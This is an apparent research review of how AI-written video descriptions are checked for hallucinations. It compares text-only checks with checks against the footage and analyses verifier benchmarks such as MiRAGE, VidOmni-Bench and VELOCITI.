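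One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes fit the scene. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) found this in text. Embeddings easily caught answers swapped in from other questions but missed real hallucinations that stayed on topic and sounded plausible. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a caption of a Mac desktop mentions a Safari icon that is not there. Most models missed the error, presumably because Mac desktops usually have that icon.

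Planted errors can still help researchers choose between verifiers. The models in DetailVerifyBench ranked in much the same order on planted and real errors, with a correlation of 0.86 between the rankings by F1. But researchers would need real errors to estimate how many mistakes a verifier will miss.

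## Do text-only checks agree with checks against the footage?

To test whether the two kinds of check agree, researchers must apply both to the same descriptions and compare the results with human verdicts. Liu and Wan's 2023 study did part of this, but the metrics it tested relied on CLIP, which is poor at comparing text with pictures. The MiRAGE study is a better test of current methods because it checks individual claims and includes separate human judgements for each kind of evidence.

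### The MiRAGE study

Martin and colleagues used ten WikiVideo topics, six about events before 2024 and four about events in 2025. Three systems wrote an article on each topic:

- Qwen3, a language model, wrote without any videos. Software then gave each sentence a citation by finding the video that matched it best.
- CAG, the method from the WikiVideo paper that merges summaries of several videos, worked from the right videos for the event.
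- CAG also worked from videos that a search system had retrieved, which could include irrelevant ones.

People judged the 30 articles in three ways. Three raters scored each article's overall quality from 1 to 5. Three annotators compared each article with the reference, claim by claim. Five annotators watched the videos and judged whether the articles were grounded in them.

For each topic, the researchers ranked the three systems by every automatic measure and every human judgement, then used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings. The paper's current version gives these results, with tau multiplied by 100:

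| Ranking by | Compared with ranking by | Tau × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision against the footage | Human grounding judgements | 73.3 |
| RAGAS Faithfulness | Human grounding judgements | 3.0 |
| BERTScore | Human grounding judgements | 0.0 |
| Precision against the reference | Human grounding judgements | −6.7 |
| ROUGE | Human grounding judgements | −11.5 |
| Precision against the footage | Human checks against the reference | −3.3 |
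| Precision against the reference | Human checks against the reference | 77.2 |
| Human grounding judgements | Overall quality ratings | 11.9 |

Each precision measure agreed well with people who used the same evidence as the measure, but hardly at all with people who used the other kind. Picking the most grounded of the three systems by text-only score would have worked about as well as guessing.

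ROUGE and BERTScore show the same pattern. In the paper's first version, they agreed closely with the human checks against the reference, averaging 68 and 78 across the three annotators. Neither helped predict the grounding judgements.

The low score for RAGAS Faithfulness is harder to explain, because Faithfulness also checks claims against videos. As the first version describes it, Faithfulness uses only the videos the system worked from, while precision against the footage uses every relevant video. A system that retrieves a video of the wrong fire can describe it faithfully and still write an ungrounded article about Notre-Dame. That would lower the agreement between the two scores, though a drop from 73.3 to 3.0 seems large for this difference alone to explain.

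### How the rankings come apart

Suppose three systems each write an article about the Notre-Dame fire containing 20 claims. These figures are made up:

| Article | Claims the footage supports | Claims the reference supports |
|---|---|---|
| Written without videos | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) |
| Written from retrieved videos | 15 (75%) | 8 (40%) |
| Written from the right videos | 18 (90%) | 6 (30%) |

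The model without videos writes from memory, so it tends to state facts typical of an encyclopedia. Several of them, such as the number of injured workers, do not appear in the footage. The model with the right videos describes the smoke, the trees and the crowd, all visible in the footage but mostly absent from the reference. The two checks rank the articles in opposite orders, which gives a tau of −100.

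Martin and colleagues explain some of their results similarly. They note that VLMs often produce claims such as "smoke billowed from the tower", which the footage supports but a high-level article leaves out. Claims that the reference supports but the footage doesn't should be rare, because a WikiVideo reference contains only claims that at least one video supports.

The explanation is plausible, but agreement between rankings can't confirm it. The annotators checked the articles' claims against both the videos and the reference, so it should be possible to count the claims they accepted based on the videos but rejected based on the reference. Sorting those claims into visual details and other facts would show how much of the disagreement comes from visual details.

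### How strong is the evidence?

Three systems make only three pairs per topic. Without ties, tau for one topic can only be 100, 33, −33 or −100, so other values come from averaging over topics. An average of 73.3 would mean two rankings agreed on 26 of the 30 pairs, and −6.7 would mean they agreed on 14.

If two rankings were unrelated, their average would fall between about −40 and 40 in 95% of studies this size, so the results of 73.3 and 77.2 are unlikely to be luck. But the study is too small to rule out a modest link between text-only scores and grounding.

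The choice of systems may also have made the task easy. If people judged the article written without videos least grounded on every topic, a measure that always ranked it last and ordered the other two at random would average 67, not far below 73.3. The high score could therefore come from separating articles written with videos from those written without, which is useful but much easier than ranking two systems that both use video.

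The choice of verifier matters even more. Martin and colleagues got 73.3 with Qwen3.5, but 20.0 on the same measure with CLUE. The paper's first version used an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, and reported 21.5. With ten topics, neither lower score can be distinguished from chance.

The study gives fairly good evidence that text-only checks miss differences in grounding, but weaker evidence that automatic footage checks can find them. Precision against the reference scored 6.6 in the first version and −6.7 in the current one, both close to zero. ROUGE and BERTScore also failed, and neither uses a verifier, so verifier errors can't explain their failure.

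The five annotators also divided the claims between them, so each claim has only one grounding judgement, and the WikiVideo pilot had already shown that people often disagree about what a picture supports. A strict annotator could change the ranking of the three systems if the annotators split up the systems within a topic. If each annotator took whole topics instead, a strict one would lower all three systems' scores without changing their order.

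Random mistakes would usually push tau towards zero, so they do not easily explain a score of 73.3. A shared bias might explain it if, for example, both the annotators and Qwen3.5 accepted plausible statements about an event without finding the evidence.

### What the quality raters judged

The grounding judgements barely agreed with the quality ratings. Tau was 18.2, −5.5 and 23.0 for the three raters, an average of 11.9. The raters' instructions are a simpler explanation for these figures than readers not caring much about grounding.

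The instructions list factuality, adequacy, coherence, relevance and fluency, in that order. Raters judge factuality by whether an article's statements are true "given what the reference says about that topic", and adequacy by whether the article captures all the information in the reference. According to the paper's first version, the low agreement is not unexpected, because the raters used the reference rather than the videos.

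These instructions alone could produce the disagreement. A rater might mark an article down for mentioning smoke among the trees, either because it seems irrelevant or because the reference does not confirm it. To find out whether viewers value grounding, researchers would need ratings from people who had watched the videos.

The quality ratings did agree with the human checks against the reference. In the first version, the average tau across all pairings of raters and annotators was 66 for precision and coverage combined, 66 for coverage alone, and 50 for precision alone. So the raters seem to have rewarded articles mainly for including what the reference includes.

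Martin and colleagues also tested WikiVideo-25, a newer dataset of events from 2025, where precision against the footage agreed with quality ratings at only 5.0. This result neither contradicts nor supports the score of 73.3, which measures agreement with grounding judgements. The strongest result for checking the footage therefore still depends on ten topics and one verifier.

A measure can also track quality ratings without tracking grounding. In the first version, an automatic check of claims against their cited videos agreed with quality ratings at 50 on average, but with grounding judgements at only 17. Because the raters judged without the videos, the measure probably reflected another difference between the systems, such as how much useful information they included.

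### Results from a larger competition

*Findings of the MAGMaR 2026 Shared Task* (Martin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with many more systems. Four teams submitted 16 entries, and the organisers added CAG as a baseline. All the systems were given the right videos and wrote articles for the same 19 queries. Three judges rated the articles from 1 to 5 and chose the best one for each query.

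The competition used WikiVideo-25, whose references start from the videos rather than from Wikipedia. Annotators watched each video, wrote claims that it supported, and then combined them into broader statements. This should make the references closer to the footage, although they can still leave out details.

Each query also describes the person asking, such as a statistician who wants seat numbers and vote shares from the 2025 Canadian election. A description of the crowd at a rally might be grounded in the footage but useless to the statistician. Some query writers had seen only the videos' titles, so they could ask for information the videos do not contain.

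The published scores for information precision and coverage come from text-only checks, with CLUE as the verifier. Papers from two competing teams, *CRAFT* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) and *TRACE* (Yan, Gorugantu and colleagues, 2026), describe these scores as comparisons with reference material. *TRACE* also labels the citation scores as reference scores, but *CRAFT* describes citation precision as a check against the cited videos.

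The judges' ratings cover overall quality, so the competition does not directly compare text-only checks with grounding judgements. It can show whether automatic scores predict which articles people prefer. Kendall's tau, calculated from the published scores, suggests that they do not:

| Automatic score | Tau × 100, all 17 systems | Tau × 100, 14 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Information precision | −9 | 10 |
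| Information coverage | −13 | −4 |
| Citation precision | 1 | 22 |
| Citation coverage | 9 | 9 |

The second column of results leaves out three systems that seem to lack ratings for some queries. With 14 systems, unrelated rankings would usually give a tau between about −39 and 39, so none of these results is clearly different from zero. Many entries are variants of the same system, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent systems would.

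Martin and colleagues attribute most of the gap between human and automatic scores to systems that decline to answer. The organisers say that the judges rewarded systems for admitting that the videos lacked the information, but these admissions lowered the automatic scores. The judges' favourite entry, MARQUIS-iter-qa-base, had an average rating of 3.83 but an information precision of only 0.35, while CAG had a rating of 3.09 and a precision of 0.76.

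Chakraborty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built the favourite, give a more mixed account in *MARQUIS*. Their system breaks a query into smaller questions, looks for answers in the videos, asks follow-up questions, and writes an article from what it finds. It correctly declined to answer some queries because the videos did not contain the answer. On others, it failed to find information that was in the videos and produced an empty or nearly empty article.

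Because of these failures, the system scored zero on every automatic measure for both queries about a typhoon in Alaska, while CAG's information precision was 94% and 88%. On one query about the Canadian election, which the system did answer, its information precision was 43% and its coverage was 61%, the same as CAG's. Precision is undefined for an article with no claims, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Counting it as zero is a choice that lowers the system's average.

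The judges may not have rated the missing articles at all. With three judges and 19 queries, each system should have 57 ratings, and 14 of the 17 published averages are possible with 57 whole-number ratings. The favourite's average of 3.833 is not, and neither is a close variant's 3.694. Both are possible with 36 ratings, which would cover only 12 queries.

If that is what happened, the human average leaves out failures that the automatic average counts as zero. If every judge had given the favourite the lowest rating, 1, on the other seven queries, its average would fall from 3.83 to 2.79, below CAG's. The competition would then be weak evidence that people reward a system for declining to answer. Missing ratings can't fully explain the low agreement, though, because agreement is also low among the 14 systems that seem to have a full set.

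Writing style is another reason for the low agreement. One of Chakraborty and colleagues' entries just listed its findings with citations. Its information precision was 0.71, higher than most, but its average rating was 2.67 and no judge chose any of its articles as the best. Besides content, the judges rated coherence and fluency, which a claim-by-claim check doesn't measure.

Yan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same competition, that MiRAGE is a reliable proxy for human judgement. They report that their best-rated entry, which came second with the judges at 3.83, had the best combined automatic score of the entries they compared. But the organisers' results include three more entries from the same team. The judges rated all three much lower, from 2.58 to 2.70, even though their combined automatic scores were higher, at about 0.54 to 0.55 compared with 0.50 for the best-rated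 entry.

Even the judges' average ratings and their votes for best article did not always match. The entry C2F-RAG-01 had the third-lowest average rating but won six of the 57 votes, while CAG had a much higher average and won one. A low correlation with one human measure of quality is therefore not enough to dismiss an automatic score, especially one meant to measure something narrower.

### When is a text-only check good enough?

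The first version of the MiRAGE paper recommends ROUGE, BERTScore, and the versions of its own information and citation scores that use the reference for quick tests or when computing power is limited. For a full evaluation, it recommends ROUGE, BERTScore, RAGAS Faithfulness, and the versions of its scores that use the footage. In both cases, it advises reporting precision and coverage separately as well as the combined score.

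The reason to use the quick set is its cost, not its agreement with the footage. The later result of 3.0 for Faithfulness weakens the case for including Faithfulness in the full set, at least as a test of whether an article is grounded in the event's videos.

A text-only check is the right choice when the question is about the reference. If an editor has a list of facts that an article must include, comparing the article with the list measures coverage directly. Low precision can also be a sign that the article contains off-topic material.

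Text-only scores can help a developer compare two versions of the same system if both describe about the same amount of visual detail. If the new version describes more, the developer should check a sample of the rejected claims against the footage before concluding that lower precision means more errors. Text-only scores alone are not a sound basis for ranking systems by how much they hallucinate.

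How well a text-only check agrees with the footage may also depend on the kind of reference it uses. The first version of MiRAGE compared 15 automatic measures with the grounding judgements, and the one that agreed best, at 44.8, was text-only. It checked each claim against a list of reference claims that annotators had found in the cited video. Unlike an ordinary article about the event, such a list contains information from people who watched that video. With 15 measures and only ten topics, one score this high could be luck, so the idea needs a larger test.

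Researchers can also use the reference to reduce the number of footage checks. If every claim in the reference has support from at least one video, only the claims that the reference doesn't support need to go to the video verifier. For example, if the reference supports 15 of an article's 40 claims, checking the other 25 against each of eight videos separately takes 200 requests instead of 320. The reduction would be smaller for highly visual descriptions, because the reference would support fewer of their claims.

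This shortcut does not work for citations or for a description of a single clip, because the support for a reference claim may come from a different video. It also requires a reference, which may not exist. Bhosale and colleagues could calculate ROUGE and BERTScore for only eight of the 19 competition queries, because they had no reference reports for the others.

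## How accurately do models check claims against footage?

Published results on how accurately models check claims against footage vary widely. In one benchmark from September 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of statements that differed in a single detail, and got both statements right in 84% of pairs. In another benchmark from the same month, it missed about 60% of the incorrect sentences in an average caption written by a model.

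*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (November 2026) found that a verifier can also score well without any video. It tested open models on 400 videos with the frames in order, shuffled or missing. Each item paired a true statement with a false one. When the false statement denied that the event happened, InternVL3.5-38B scored 75% without video. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 8%, perhaps because it had no sign of the event and so chose the denial. When the false statement closely matched the content of the true one, both models scored about 55% without video, near the 50% expected from guessing. A score of 75% on the denial pairs therefore wouldn't show that InternVL3.5-38B had used the footage.

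One verifier in the study reasoned step by step before answering and scored 64% on the closely matched pairs when the frames were in order. Shuffling the frames lowered its score only to 61%, while removing the video lowered it to 52.5%. The verifier used the images, but either it made little use of their order or few of the pairs depended on it.

Khedia and colleagues tested two newer models as judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. The number of defects Gemini found in a caption barely distinguished the descriptions that reviewers accepted from those they rejected. This is partly because Gemini counted defects in both the overall description and a separate timeline, and 35% of the accepted descriptions came with at least one timeline segment that the same reviewer rejected. Gemini could therefore be right to report defects in a caption whose description the reviewer had accepted. But agreement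 between the two models on whether a reviewer had missed a defect was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25.

### Statements that differ in one detail

*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) tested 15 verifiers on 800 pairs of statements about videos that average about 50 seconds. The statements in each pair differ in one planted detail, such as whether a door is open or closed. The verifier judges each statement separately and gets credit only if it accepts the true one and rejects the false one. Tossing a coin for each statement would get 25% of the pairs right.

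| Verifier | Accepts the true statement | Rejects the false statement | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 84.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 92.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.1% | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| FIFA (splits text into claims) | 44.3% | 88.9% | 34.6% |
| EMScore | 66.6% | 37.1% | 6.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 72.4% | 25.6% | 2.1% |

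LLaVA-NeXT-Video, an older open model, scored far below chance because it gave both statements the same verdict in about 94% of pairs. EMScore did the same in about 91%. Unlike ActivityNet-FOIL, where EMScore did well, this test requires the scores for the true and false statements to fall on opposite sides of a fixed threshold.

FIFA scored highest among the four tools built specifically to detect hallucinations. General-purpose models did much better, even though FIFA checks individual claims. Chen and colleagues point out that FIFA's result depends on both how it splits text into claims and what evidence it gathers, so either step could explain its lower score.

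Most verifiers had more trouble with actions, the order of events and camera movements than with objects and their properties. On captions, Gemini 3 Flash got 56% of the action pairs right. On the camera-movement pairs in captions, GPT-5 got 36% right and the open model Qwen3.6-27B got 60%. Judging by these percentages, the camera comparison involves only 42 pairs, of which GPT-5 got 15 right and Qwen3.6-27B got 25.

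These pairs are easier to check than ordinary captions. Chen and colleagues used only facts for which the video has decisive evidence, and they excluded causes and intentions. They also acknowledge that real descriptions can contain several errors that affect one another.

### Errors that models really made

Kim and colleagues built VidOmni-Bench from unedited model-written captions. Its 500 videos last from 4 seconds to 90 minutes and fall into five equal groups: nearly static scenes, body movement, hands using objects, crowds, and videos with several scenes. Five models wrote 2,500 captions for these videos, and human annotators labelled about 64,000 sentences from them as correct, incorrect or unknown.

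The verifier receives the video and a whole caption, 579 words on average, then labels every sentence. It is instructed to give all the labels before the reasons, so a model that does no private reasoning cannot use its explanation to improve its labels.

The scores measure how well a verifier finds incorrect sentences. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are incorrect, recall is the share of incorrect sentences that the verifier flags, and F1 combines the two. Kim and colleagues calculate each score for every caption and average the results across captions.

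| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with sound | 54.7% | 39.9% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without sound | 54.6% | 37.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39.3% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 35.4% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 25.0% | 12.7% | 14.1% |
| Keye-VL 1.5 8B | 19.1% | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| video-SALMONN 2+ 72B, with sound | 5.7% | 3.4% | 3.7% |

The weaker models have lower average precision than random flagging would produce. About 35% of the sentences in an average caption are incorrect, so a model that flagged sentences at random would be right about 35% of the time. The seven-billion-parameter version of video-SALMONN 2+ had an average precision of 0.1% with sound. A score this low makes sense only if a caption with no flags counts as zero, in which case the weakest models' scores mainly reflect how rarely they flag anything.

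### Would flagging every sentence do better?

An F1 of 41.7% is hard to interpret without a baseline. A simple one is to flag every sentence without watching the video. If a share q of a caption's sentences is incorrect, this rule has a precision of q and a recall of 100%, so

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

The rule scores 52% on a caption in which 35% of the sentences are incorrect. Its average score over many captions also depends on how the errors are spread among them. The average is highest when every caption that contains errors has the same share of incorrect sentences. It is lowest when nearly all the errors are in captions that are entirely incorrect, and it then about equals the average share of incorrect sentences per caption.

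Kim and colleagues give the average share of incorrect sentences after removing those labelled unknown, along with the share of captions that contain at least one error. These figures set limits on what the rule could score, with error-free captions counted as zero:

| Captions written by | Incorrect sentences in an average caption | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 24–38% |
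| Qwen3-VL 32B | 26.5% | 27–41% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 39.5% | 40–54% |
| Keye-VL 1.5 8B | 40.6% | 41–56% |
| video-SALMONN 2+ 72B | 44.9% | 45–60% |
| All five models | 35.1% | 35–50% |

The best verifier, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 41.7%, which falls inside the range for all five models, so the published averages do not show that it beats the rule of flagging everything. It would beat the rule only if the errors were heavily concentrated in very bad captions, which is possible because Keye-VL and video-SALMONN 2+ wrote the repeated sentences that annotators had to mark incorrect. Every other verifier scored below 35%, so flagging everything would beat all of them.

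This does not make Gemini 3 Flash useless, because F1 gives no credit for leaving correct sentences alone. Suppose a caption has 20 sentences, seven of them incorrect:

| | Sentences flagged | Errors caught | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A selective verifier | 5 | 3 | 60% | 43% | 50% |
| Flagging everything | 20 | 7 | 35% | 100% | 52% |

The selective verifier has a slightly lower F1, but an editor could check its five flags quickly and would find three real errors. Flagging everything doesn't help the editor find errors. Gemini 3 Flash's flags do help, with a precision of 55% compared with 35% for flagging everything. The editor still couldn't assume that the other sentences were correct, because the verifier misses more errors than it catches.

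### Error type, length, size and sound

Kim and colleagues sorted the errors into ten types. Five can be visible in a single frame, such as a wrong object or position. The other five involve time: actions, order, causes, frequency and changes of state. Larger versions of the same models caught more errors of both kinds than smaller versions did, but the improvement was greater for errors visible in a single frame.

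Larger models usually had higher F1 scores. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 3.6% with two billion parameters to 21.7% with 32 billion. But InternVL3.5's score peaked at 19.4% with 14 billion parameters and fell to 14.1% with 38 billion.

The results for length are less intuitive. In the more complex video groups, Gemini 3 Flash's F1 fell as the videos got shorter, while the lengths at which Qwen3-VL did poorly varied from group to group. Groups are hard to compare because F1 tends to rise with the share of incorrect sentences, even if the verifier is no better. Captions of complex videos generally had more incorrect sentences, which would raise a verifier's F1 on those videos.

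Some of the differences may also be noise. Kim and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL 32B at rates from one to ten frames per second and found no consistent improvement. On the nearly static videos, F1 was 27% at one frame per second, 15% at two and 18% at higher rates. Extra frames of a nearly static scene add almost no information, so the 12-point drop suggests that F1 for a single group is unstable.

Adding sound improved Gemini 3 Flash's score by 1.9 points overall. The gain was 3.3 points for videos with meaningful speech and 4.2 for those with relevant sound effects, with no significant change when the audio was only background noise. Both versions of video-SALMONN 2+ got worse with sound. All models were instructed to judge sentences on "the visual evidence", even when they also received audio, so the experiment may understate how much sound can help.

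### Do models overlook their own mistakes?

Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 above 40% when checking other models' captions but only 21.9% when checking its own. Kim and colleagues call this self-preference bias, meaning that models tend to accept sentences they wrote themselves.

F1 itself explains part of the drop, because Gemini's captions contain the fewest incorrect sentences, which lowers F1 for most verifiers. InternVL3.5 38B is a better test because its own captions contain more incorrect sentences (39.5%) than the other four models' captions do on average (34%). That should have raised its F1 on its own captions, but it scored 7.7% on them and, judging from its overall average, about 16% on the others.

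Khedia and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed an average of 1.19 defects in each of its own captions and between 1.64 and 2.48 in those of the other four models it judged. Human reviewers, however, corrected Gemini's overall descriptions most often, changing 41.5% of them compared with at most 32.1% for each of the other four models. Gemini wrote the shortest captions in the study, which gave a judge less to object to, but that seems unlikely to explain such a reversal. Kimi K3 also found fewer defects in its own captions, 0.48 on average compared with 0.74.

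A model may accept its own wrong descriptions because it prefers its own writing or because it misperceives the video the same way both times. For example, a model that mistakes a jar for a cup when it describes a video will probably make the same mistake when it checks the description. Rewording the captions before the check would help separate these explanations, because it changes the style but not what the model misperceives.

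A second verifier can catch some of the errors the first one misses. Kim and colleagues flagged a sentence if either the model that wrote it or another model marked it incorrect. Adding InternVL3.5 raised F1 from 5.3% to 26.2% for Qwen3-VL's captions, and adding GPT-5 mini raised it from 21.9% to 25.1% for Gemini 3 Flash's. But a second verifier can only add flags, and extra flags can raise F1 even if they are no better than random. Flagging every sentence in Qwen3-VL's captions would give an F1 of at least 26.5%, slightly higher than the two verifiers achieved together. Comparing the extra flags with the same number of random ones would show how much the second verifier contributes.

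### Claims from WikiVideo

Martin and colleagues tested verifiers on separate claims from WikiVideo in the MiRAGE paper. They used claims that a video supports and, according to their appendix, added an equal number that nothing in the video supports, chosen at random. The verifier answered for one claim and one video at a time. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Verifier | Picture and on-screen text | Sound and picture together |
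|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 79.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 76.3% | – |
| CLUE, 3 billion parameters | 74.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7 billion parameters | 50.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.1% | – |

Qwen3.5 was the best of these on pictures, and CLUE was the better of the two verifiers tested on sound and picture together. CLUE also scored 89.8% on sound alone, but that figure combines WikiVideo with Clotho, a set of short everyday recordings. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference*, which introduced CLUE, reports 95.8% on Clotho and 70.2% on WikiVideo's sound. In the same paper, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 81.1% on WikiVideo's pictures, which is higher than CLUE's score, despite the paper's statement that CLUE outperforms every baseline.

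Qwen2.5-VL's score of 22.1% raises a question about the whole test. If half the claims have support, guessing would score 50%. Reversing all the model's answers would raise its score to 77.9%, so the software may have misread its yes/no answers. When the model gave percentages instead, its errors were similar in size to Qwen2.5-Omni's. Both papers report the 22.1% score, but the MiRAGE paper lists the model with seven billion parameters and *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* lists it with 32 billion, so one of the sizes is probably a mistake.

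Another possibility is that the labels were unbalanced. If 77.9% of the picture claims had support, a verifier that rejected everything would score exactly 22.1%, and one that accepted everything would score 77.9%, higher than CLUE and close to Qwen3.5's 79.6%. One result is consistent with this. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* reports that CLUE's accuracy on pictures falls steadily as the threshold for accepting a claim rises, and suggests that the label distribution is one reason. With balanced labels, accuracy should start near 50%, when the threshold is so low that CLUE accepts nearly everything, and rise before it falls. Separate results for supported and unsupported claims, like those Chen and colleagues give, would show whether Qwen3.5 does much better than accepting everything.

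### How CLUE estimates a probability

Training CLUE required probabilities for thousands of claims. Collecting these from people would have been expensive, so the researchers got them from larger "teacher" models, one for video and one for sound.

The teacher scores each claim five times, with some randomness, and the researchers use the average as the training label. Scores of 70%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 90%, for example, give a label of 80%. On a set of claims that people had also rated, averaging raised the video teacher's accuracy from 66% to 86%. The paper also reports that averaging cut the teacher's mean squared error to 0.0000156, which would mean a typical error of 0.4 percentage points. Such a small error is hard to reconcile with getting one verdict in seven wrong, so the accuracy figure is safer to rely on.

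CLUE divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 bins, each with its own token. It spreads its confidence over the bins, and its estimate is the weighted average

estimate = Σ vᵢ × Pᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of bin i and Pᵢ is the probability CLUE assigns to that bin. If CLUE assigned a probability of 60% to a bin worth 0.9 and 40% to one worth 0.8, its estimate would be 0.86.

The training target is a narrow bell curve around the teacher's average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a label of 80%, about 95% of the target lies between 70% and 90%. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far CLUE's distribution P is from the target Q:

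divergence = Σ Qᵢ × log(Qᵢ / Pᵢ)

The divergence is large when CLUE gives little probability to bins where the target has a lot. When the researchers trained the same model to predict a single number instead, its accuracy fell from 74.6% to 61.0% on pictures and from 95.8% to 49.8% on Clotho.

Four expert annotators gave percentage ratings to 2,526 pairs of videos and claims, covering ten events that were not in CLUE's training data. Measured against those ratings, CLUE's mean squared error was 0.078 for pictures, 0.084 for sound and 0.079 for both together. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 28 to 29 percentage points. Answering 50% every time would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25.

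For pictures, Qwen3-VL-32B had higher yes/no accuracy than CLUE but a worse mean squared error, at 0.105. People gave an average rating of about 60% to the claims that Qwen3-VL-32B scored as least likely to be supported. CLUE's percentages therefore seem more useful than Qwen3-VL's for judging how doubtful a claim is. CLUE had an advantage, though, because it was trained on WikiVideo claims about other events and Qwen3-VL was not.

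CLUE relies on the video. When the researchers removed it and left only the claim, accuracy on pictures fell from 74.6% to 46.5%. Sound contributed less on WikiVideo, where accuracy was 70.2% with it and 61.0% without it. On Clotho, CLUE judged 71.6% of claims correctly from their wording alone, so that dataset's false claims must often be recognisable without listening.

The result for sound and picture together looks fragile. Using 200 bins instead of 100 lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 56.6%, although finer bins should make little difference. Changing the width of the bell curve, using one teacher judgement instead of five, and mixing sound and video in the same training batches each lowered it to between 56% and 60%. A version built on a Google Gemma model reached 57.5%. The published 70.1% may therefore be partly due to a lucky training run, and repeated runs with the same settings would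 show how much. The result for pictures was steadier, staying at about 70% or above under the same changes to CLUE's settings.

### Why do the benchmarks give such different impressions?

Some of the difference comes from the measures used. Accuracy includes the correct sentences that a verifier accepts, while F1 on VidOmni-Bench measures only how well it finds errors. But a large difference remains after converting the results to the same measure. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 98.3% of true statements and rejected 84.6% of false ones. At those rates, if 35% of the sentences in a set were incorrect, it would achieve 96% precision, 85% recall and an F1 of 90%. Its F1 on VidOmni-Bench was 41.7%.

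The kind of error is probably a major reason accuracy varies. A planted error changes one detail that the video clearly shows, whereas a model's own mistakes tend to fit the scene, as Wang and colleagues found with still images. WikiVideo's unsupported claims may be true but not covered by the clip. A verifier can reject such a claim because the video contains nothing about it, but it has to follow the action to reject a sentence that describes the right person in the right place doing slightly the wrong thing.

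VidOmni-Bench is also harder in other ways. A sentence counts as incorrect if any part of it is wrong, and the verifier has to judge hundreds of words at once. The evidence needed to check a caption covers about half the video on average, and some videos last more than an hour. The human labels are also less certain, because annotators often disagreed. If some of the final labels are wrong, even a perfect verifier would lose points.

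For ordinary captions, VidOmni-Bench is probably the better guide, because it uses errors that models actually made. WikiVideo is closer to checking an article about a news event, where many of the doubtful claims are about names, dates and numbers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini are no longer their makers' best models, so current models may do better on both benchmarks.

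## What leads a model's verdict astray?

Besides overlooking their own mistakes, verifiers may tend to answer yes, guess from the wording of a claim, or receive frames that miss the event. An accuracy score cannot separate these causes, so researchers change one thing at a time, such as the caption, the prompt or the video, and check whether the verdict changes.

### Accepting both captions

In *VELOCITI*, Saravanan, Gupta and colleagues tested whether models that accept a correct caption also reject a false one. They used ten-second film clips and seven kinds of false caption. In one clip, a man in grey trousers spins on one leg. One false caption attributes the spin to a warrior in brown who isn't in the clip, and another to a man in a black hat who is in it. Other false captions change the action, how it is done or the order of two events. People checked that the correct captions fit the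 clips and the false ones did not.

Like Chen and colleagues' test, VELOCITI gives credit for a pair of captions only if the model accepts the correct one and rejects the false one. An older rule requires only that the model give "yes" a higher probability for the correct caption than for the false one, so guessing would score 50% instead of 25%.

In an example from the paper, a video shows a red traffic light. A model gives "yes" a probability of 70% when the caption says the light is red and 60% when the caption says it is green. The older rule marks the pair as correct, although the model would answer yes to both captions.

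LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with 72 billion parameters, scored 83.6% under the older rule and 43.1% under the strict one. People scored 93.0% under the strict rule. The commercial models and the people judged a sample of 150 pairs per test:

| Model | Accepts the correct caption | Rejects the false one, after accepting the correct one | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 93.9% | 17.1% | 15.9% |
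| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.8% | 25.4% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 85.9% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 80.4% | 53.6% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 72.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.0% | 66.2% | 49.3% |

These figures imply that Qwen2-VL accepted both captions in about 78% of pairs and the larger LLaVA-OneVision in about 37%. GPT-4o instead rejected more than a third of the correct captions. All these models date from 2024. Gemini 3 Flash did much better on Chen and colleagues' pairs, so newer models probably accept false captions less readily, though the two tests use different errors.

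Gemini 1.5 Flash got 92% of pairs right when the false caption described an unrelated clip, but only 3% when the false caption reversed two events in the actual clip. The model seems to accept a caption if the right people and actions are present, without checking their order.

### Training a verifier to reject false claims

In *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding*, Pu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on about 117,000 examples to accept supported captions and reject ones with a small error. Its accuracy on the VideoHallucer benchmark rose from 67.8% to 75.4%. The gap between its accuracy on true and false statements shrank from 22.4 to 7.3 points on VideoHallucer and from 28.9 to 2.1 points on a second benchmark, HAVEN.

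In some of the training examples, the model had to describe the clip briefly before giving its verdict. On VideoHallucer, training only on these examples cut the gap to 6.3 points, while training only on immediate yes/no answers left it at 28.8. On HAVEN, both kinds of training nearly closed the gap, so the benefit of describing the clip first may depend on the test.

In samples of 200, annotators agreed with 97.5% of the training labels that marked a caption as true but only 78% of those that marked one as false. The verifier may therefore have learned to reject some correct captions.

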